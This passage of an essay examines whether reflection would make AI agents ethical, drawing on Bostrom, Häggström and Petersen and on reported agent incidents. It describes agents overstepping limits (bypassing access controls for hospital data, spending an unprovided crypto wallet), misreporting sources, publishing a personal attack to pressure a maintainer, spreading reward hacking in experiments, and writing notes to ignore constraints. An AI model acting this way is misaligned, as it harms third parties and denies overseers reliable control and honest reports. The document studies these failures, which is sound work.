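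Häggström concedes that his case is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why the paperclip maker couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is the better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, making paperclips had never been its final goal. But this answer assumes that agents can have stable final goals, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

Even a morally perfect AI might not spare humanity. In a later book, Bostrom considers the possibility that maximising pleasure is the right thing to do. An AI that acted on this might turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon also admit that there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they don't advocate that position.

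Their best evidence is that people revise their goals. Bostrom and Häggström reply that people often don't know exactly what their final goals are. Someone who leaves a lucrative job after a friend's funeral may have discovered that she had always valued her family more than money. Bostrom finds parenthood harder to explain, because people decide to have a child knowing that they will come to value it in a way they don't yet. He suggests that they may already want to become the kind of person who cares like that. This may be true, but it is hard to test, because whatever people come to want, one can always credit them with a deeper goal that favoured the change.

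Human examples show that a generally intelligent being can revise its goals, but not that it will reliably arrive at good ones, since plenty of intelligent people have pursued cruel aims all their lives. Language models may be more like people than like the paperclip maker, because nobody has written a single final goal into them and training may leave them with many conflicting tendencies. Reflection could then change their goals more easily than Häggström's mechanism suggests, and in directions that are hard to predict.

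*General purpose intelligence* defends the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which agents are possible, not about how an agent's goals change over time. In this form the thesis survives Müller and Cannon's objection, but it also proves less. They are right that the argument for existential risk is incomplete. It also needs the premise that developers might build a system capable enough to escape their control and with a harmful goal that would survive any reflection it does. How likely this is depends largely on how developers train their systems. Häggström put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at roughly 10 per cent.

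### Learning a complicated goal

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) gives a different reason to expect an AI to reflect on its goals. He argues that nobody can fully program a complicated goal. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. An AI would have to work out these details itself, which means reasoning about its final goal. From there, Petersen argues that it would probably become ethical.

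1. Learning a final goal seems to require a standard for judging it, but then meeting that standard looks like the real final goal. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, again lists this as a problem for anyone who wants AI to learn human values.
2. Coherence could be the standard. An agent can make a vague goal more precise by adjusting its beliefs, plans and goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond question.
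3. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. The man who ignores future Tuesdays can't do this. He might book surgery for a Tuesday and save money on the anaesthetic, but when Tuesday came he would be horrified and cancel.
4. Because software can split and copy itself, an AI would see no sharp line between its future self and another agent that continues its project. Nor would it see one between its past self and the people who designed it.
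5. The AI would therefore take its designers' purposes into account in working out its own, and then other people's purposes too. Petersen thinks that making one's goals cohere with everyone else's is much the same as ethical reasoning.

On this account, the AI would realise that people want paperclips for holding paper together, and would aim for useful ones.

The argument's weakest step is from understanding people's purposes to sharing them. A daughter can understand exactly why her parents wanted her to become a doctor and still become a musician. An AI could likewise know exactly what its designers meant and pursue something else. Requiring coherence doesn't solve this problem, because a cruel agent can be coherent. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering.

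Language models have learned from ordinary text what people mean by "paperclip" or "honesty", without anyone defining either word in code. This supports Petersen's view that a system can learn concepts too complicated to program. But what a model does with these concepts depends on further training, including which of its answers are rewarded.

Petersen accepts that his argument fails for an AI with a simple goal, such as making as many copies as possible of one exactly specified object. He gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent AI would automatically be ethical.

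### What serious harm would require

The dispute about reflection matters less if an AI can do serious harm without questioning its goal. To cause large-scale damage by its own actions, an AI would need at least four things, each involving a different part of critical thinking.

| Requirement | What it contributes | Critical thinking it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Finds a sequence of steps that leads to the goal | Comparing possible steps, with the goal taken as given |
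| A model of the world | Predicts how people and machines will respond | Revising beliefs on evidence, and checking premises that could spoil the plan |
| Error correction | Keeps one mistake from ruining a long task | Detecting errors, unless an outside checker does it |
| Persistence | Continues after a setback | Noticing that a method has failed and trying another |

Long tasks are hard to complete without error correction. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right will almost never complete a 500-step task if nothing catches its mistakes. But none of the four requires questioning the final goal. Questioning it may even reduce persistence, since the agent will sometimes decide that the task isn't worthwhile.

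How much an AI has to check its own reasoning depends on the kind of harm. A computer rejects a wrong password at once, so an agent trying to break in doesn't have to catch that mistake itself. An agent trying to swing an election by deceiving voters would get slower and more ambiguous feedback, so it would have to find more of its false assumptions on its own.

An AI can do much less itself and still cause harm if a person directs it. A swindler who wants to cheat pensioners can supply the goal, the plan and the persistence, and use the AI only to write convincing letters. The AI is dangerous here because it never questions the request. Müller and Cannon think the main danger is powerful instrumental AI that people design or use badly. A model that goes along with nonsense questions has a related weakness, but fixing it wouldn't stop the swindler, because his request makes sense. Checking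 its premises would reveal a problem only if he lied about what the letters were for.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In 2026, OpenAI began publishing cases in which its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, took actions nobody had authorised. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that it had described 19 of them by mid-October. In one, a government website blocked an internal model's request for hospital data, but the model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family gained access to a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not provided and made a payment from it to complete a test task.

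In both cases people had set the task, and the problem was how the model carried it out. The hospital case required planning, persistence and recognising that a first method had failed. Neither case required the model to reject its final goal. This is good evidence that an agent can do unauthorised things to complete an ordinary task, but weaker evidence about catastrophes, which would require much longer plans and meet more resistance.

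Questioning an instruction would have been enough to prevent some incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that had to cite a web page for its answer. It had worked out the answer with its own code, so it had no page to cite, and it uploaded a file and cited that instead. An honest reply would have explained that the answer came from a calculation.

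Agents can also harm individuals directly. Anthropic describes an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. When one of the library's maintainers rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores cases by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task and by what it did to conceal this. Twenty-five cases involve some of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. These agents were better at getting around obstacles than at avoiding detection. None effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

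### When the right question doesn't help

The hospital and wallet cases weaken the hope that reflection will prevent harm, because both models raised the right question. In the hospital case, the model repeatedly questioned in its chain of thought whether its actions were "ethical", then went ahead. In the wallet case, the model questioned whether it had permission to make the payment, then reasoned that the wallet was public and that someone could steal the money at any time. When it considered the ethics again later, it decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Its reasoning resembles the one-sided arguments that Perkins collected from intelligent people.

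Such sentences, like the word "wait", are imperfect evidence of reflection. If the models were reflecting, it didn't help. But they may not have been, so a developer can't assume that a model is assessing its conduct just because it writes about ethics.

Training may have encouraged this behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher whom Forlini quotes, thinks automated graders probably rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating that the graders missed, which made further cheating more likely. The grader in the hospital case marked some of the model's responses as correct. A model that is rewarded for finishing the task can keep asking about ethics as long as the answer doesn't stop it from finishing.

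### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, used controlled experiments to find out when agents break a rule they have been given. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks for passing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. The experiment is therefore a kind of test of whether agents check a problem's premises, much like the impossible beam problem.

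Most of the experiments used OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. The cheating rate was 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work and 94 per cent among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for cheating, and one wrote that team records suggested the approach "was deemed acceptable".

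This was poor reasoning. Under the team instructions, code counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so the label didn't mean anyone had approved of cheating. The rule against cheating, however, was explicit. An agent that weighed this evidence properly would have followed the rule without needing to question its goal.

The agents may also have cheated because the record showed them how. To separate the two explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When it was marked as accepted, 96 per cent of agents cheated. When they were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68 per cent still did. Both the approval and the example therefore seem to matter. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated, so an outside checker can catch a bad solution without stopping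 others from copying it.

The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the results don't show how often such cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

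### Would more reflection have helped?

More critical thinking would probably have helped some of these agents. When the record carried no labels, 54 of 84 agents copied a teammate's cheat. When an honest agent warned them, naming the faulty test and the rule, the number fell to 18. The agents could evidently respond to criticism, although someone else had to supply it. The warning was much less effective after the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82 per cent still cheated.

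Telling agents about the false premise often didn't stop them from cheating. When Vaid added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent in an older model, gpt-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent in the newer gpt-5.6-luna. The newer model's agents seem to have lacked a disposition to put the rule before the score, more than the ability to see the flaw.

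The model that spent someone else's cryptocurrency might only have found more excuses if it had thought for longer. A simple rule against spending money that nobody has given it would have been enough, and a model can follow such a rule without reflecting. These rules work best in situations their authors foresaw. In unfamiliar situations, an agent has to judge what the rule is for, which takes some critical thinking.

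### If a reflective agent rejects its goals

Reflection could also lead an agent to abandon a goal its developers wanted it to keep. While training an unreleased version of its Astra model, OpenAI found that the model had written notes instructing itself to disregard its usual constraints. In one, it wrote that it did not answer to corporations or governments and should "feel no obligation to be subservient". This happened 27 times, according to Forlini. An OpenAI researcher called that relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern.

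The notes read like the prompts that people write to make chatbots ignore their rules, and the model may have picked up the wording from such text, as base models pick up "wait". So the notes don't prove that the model had examined its goals and rejected them. They could still be dangerous, because a model that reads such instructions may follow them, whoever wrote them.

Developers have a good reason to want some constraints on what a mind can think, although Deutsch objects to them. They can't yet be sure that training has given a system the goals they intended, so they need to be able to correct it. An agent that protects its goals, as Häggström expects, would resist correction if those goals were bad, but one that revises its goals freely might lose good ones.

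Developers could try to train agents to doubt their methods, their reasoning and their authority to act, while leaving changes to their final goals to people. This is difficult because, as Petersen argues, filling in the details of a vague goal partly means choosing it. An agent that has to be helpful, for example, must decide whether that includes admitting a mistake nobody has noticed. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found notes in which the model told its future self to be transparent "only if asked".
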